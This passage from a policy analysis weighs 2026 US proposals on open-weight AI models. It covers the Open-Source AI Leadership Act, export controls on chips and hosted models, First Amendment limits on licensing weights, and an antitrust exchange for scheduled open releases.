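The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026, has a different purpose. According to the sponsor's office in *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the bill would direct the Commerce Department to find and reduce barriers to the use of American open models. The department would also publish assessments of models from "foreign adversaries", covering data security, censorship, safeguards against misuse and help with weapons, and compare the cost and performance of these models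 with those of American models. As summarised, the bill would neither ban Chinese models nor require anyone to test a model before release.

Public assessments could be useful, because some faults are hard for a user to notice. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. A company would probably never think to test for that. But the risk assessments would cover only foreign models, although an American model's help with a cyberattack is just as harmful. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* rightly accuses the bill of double standards, though the newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has its own reasons for saying so.

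None of these bills is law, and any that Congress does not pass by early January will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections and that Lieu will join the House leadership. This improves the chances of binding rules and makes New York's law more likely to survive. The FRONTIER Act would originally have stopped states from adding substantive duties in the areas it covers, but Trahan's November revision would let stricter state laws stand.

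### Three proposals for open weights

The main proposals for dealing with open weights differ in what they require and in whom they can reach:

| Proposal | Requirement | Whom it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tests before release | Every sufficiently capable model passes the same safety tests, open or closed | Developers under the government's authority | Foreign developers who refuse, and existing copies |
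| Export controls away from publication | Licences for chips, computing services or access to closed models | Suppliers and their foreign customers | Models already published, and training on permitted or smuggled chips |
| Antitrust exchange | Scheduled open releases after independent risk evaluation, in return for legal protection | Laboratories that want the protection | Everyone who declines, including Chinese developers |

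On 30 November Amodei, who doubts that open weights favour defenders, gave more detail on the compulsory tests he had proposed in July. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, his outline includes risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, independent testing, and government power to block unsafe models. The early checks suit open weights because they happen while the developer can still change its mind.

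An American law would mainly bind American developers, but it could also bar American hosting companies from offering models that had not passed the required tests. Testers could download the weights and test a model without the developer's help. The ban would cover most businesses that pay a host for access to a Chinese model, but not those that run their own copy. It would be useful for influencing developers who want American customers.

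Requiring approval before publication might also conflict with the First Amendment, which makes American courts suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who objected to needing a licence to publish encryption code, although the court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing and the government relaxed its rules. Weights are a harder case because nobody reads them the way programmers read code to learn from it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. In practice that would probably mean published criteria, a short deadline for the decision and a quick appeal to a judge.

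American export rules generally do not apply to freely available software and technology. A control on published weights would therefore need a new legal basis and would come too late anyway. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates, all before publication, are the chips used for training, computing rented from foreign data centres, and the closed models that others may distil.

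Chip controls have the strongest legal basis, because chips are goods that cross borders, but some chips get through anyway. The Straits Times reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and members of Congress are investigating whether a Singapore-based company diverted other Nvidia chips to China. Tighter enforcement could slow the next Kimi model, but it would slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones, because the controls apply regardless of what the buyer trains.

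Access to closed models is legally much less certain. When the Commerce Department cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it relied on a power over emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Treating access to a hosted model as an export was new. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that this is difficult because the weights stay in the United States while people worldwide use the model's capabilities.

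The Biden administration's January 2025 rule was more cautious than later controls, covering the weights of the most powerful closed models but not published ones. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former official Chris McGuire says the Trump administration was not enforcing the earlier model controls when it introduced its own.

Heavy use of this power could also increase demand for open-weight models. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, French president Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit in June that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt its own AI companies. A foreign business that fears losing access has a good reason to download a Chinese model. However, China may also give itself the power to restrict access. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets Beijing's proposed export controls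 as a signal that it could cut off the supply, not a decision to do so.

The Manhattan Institute's proposed antitrust exchange is the only one of the three proposals meant to produce more open releases. It would raise fewer free-speech problems than a licence to publish because laboratories would join voluntarily.

The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and old or limited enough not to give away the laboratories' most valuable work. The institute concedes that this range is narrow. The range could disappear if Chinese open-weight models keep gaining cyber abilities, because an American model that matched them might fail the risk evaluation. If a laboratory lost its legal protection after a failed evaluation, it would want the evaluators to be lenient. If it kept the protection, it could satisfy the bargain without releasing anything.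 The evaluators would have to be independent of the laboratories, and the law would have to specify how a failed test affects the next scheduled release.

The bargain also depends on Congress not granting the protection unconditionally. Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) describes a bipartisan bill from July that would make it easier to share information about threats to AI. It follows a cybersecurity law that already protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange such information. If the new bill includes the same protection without conditions, OpenAI and Anthropic would have much less reason to promise open releases in return.
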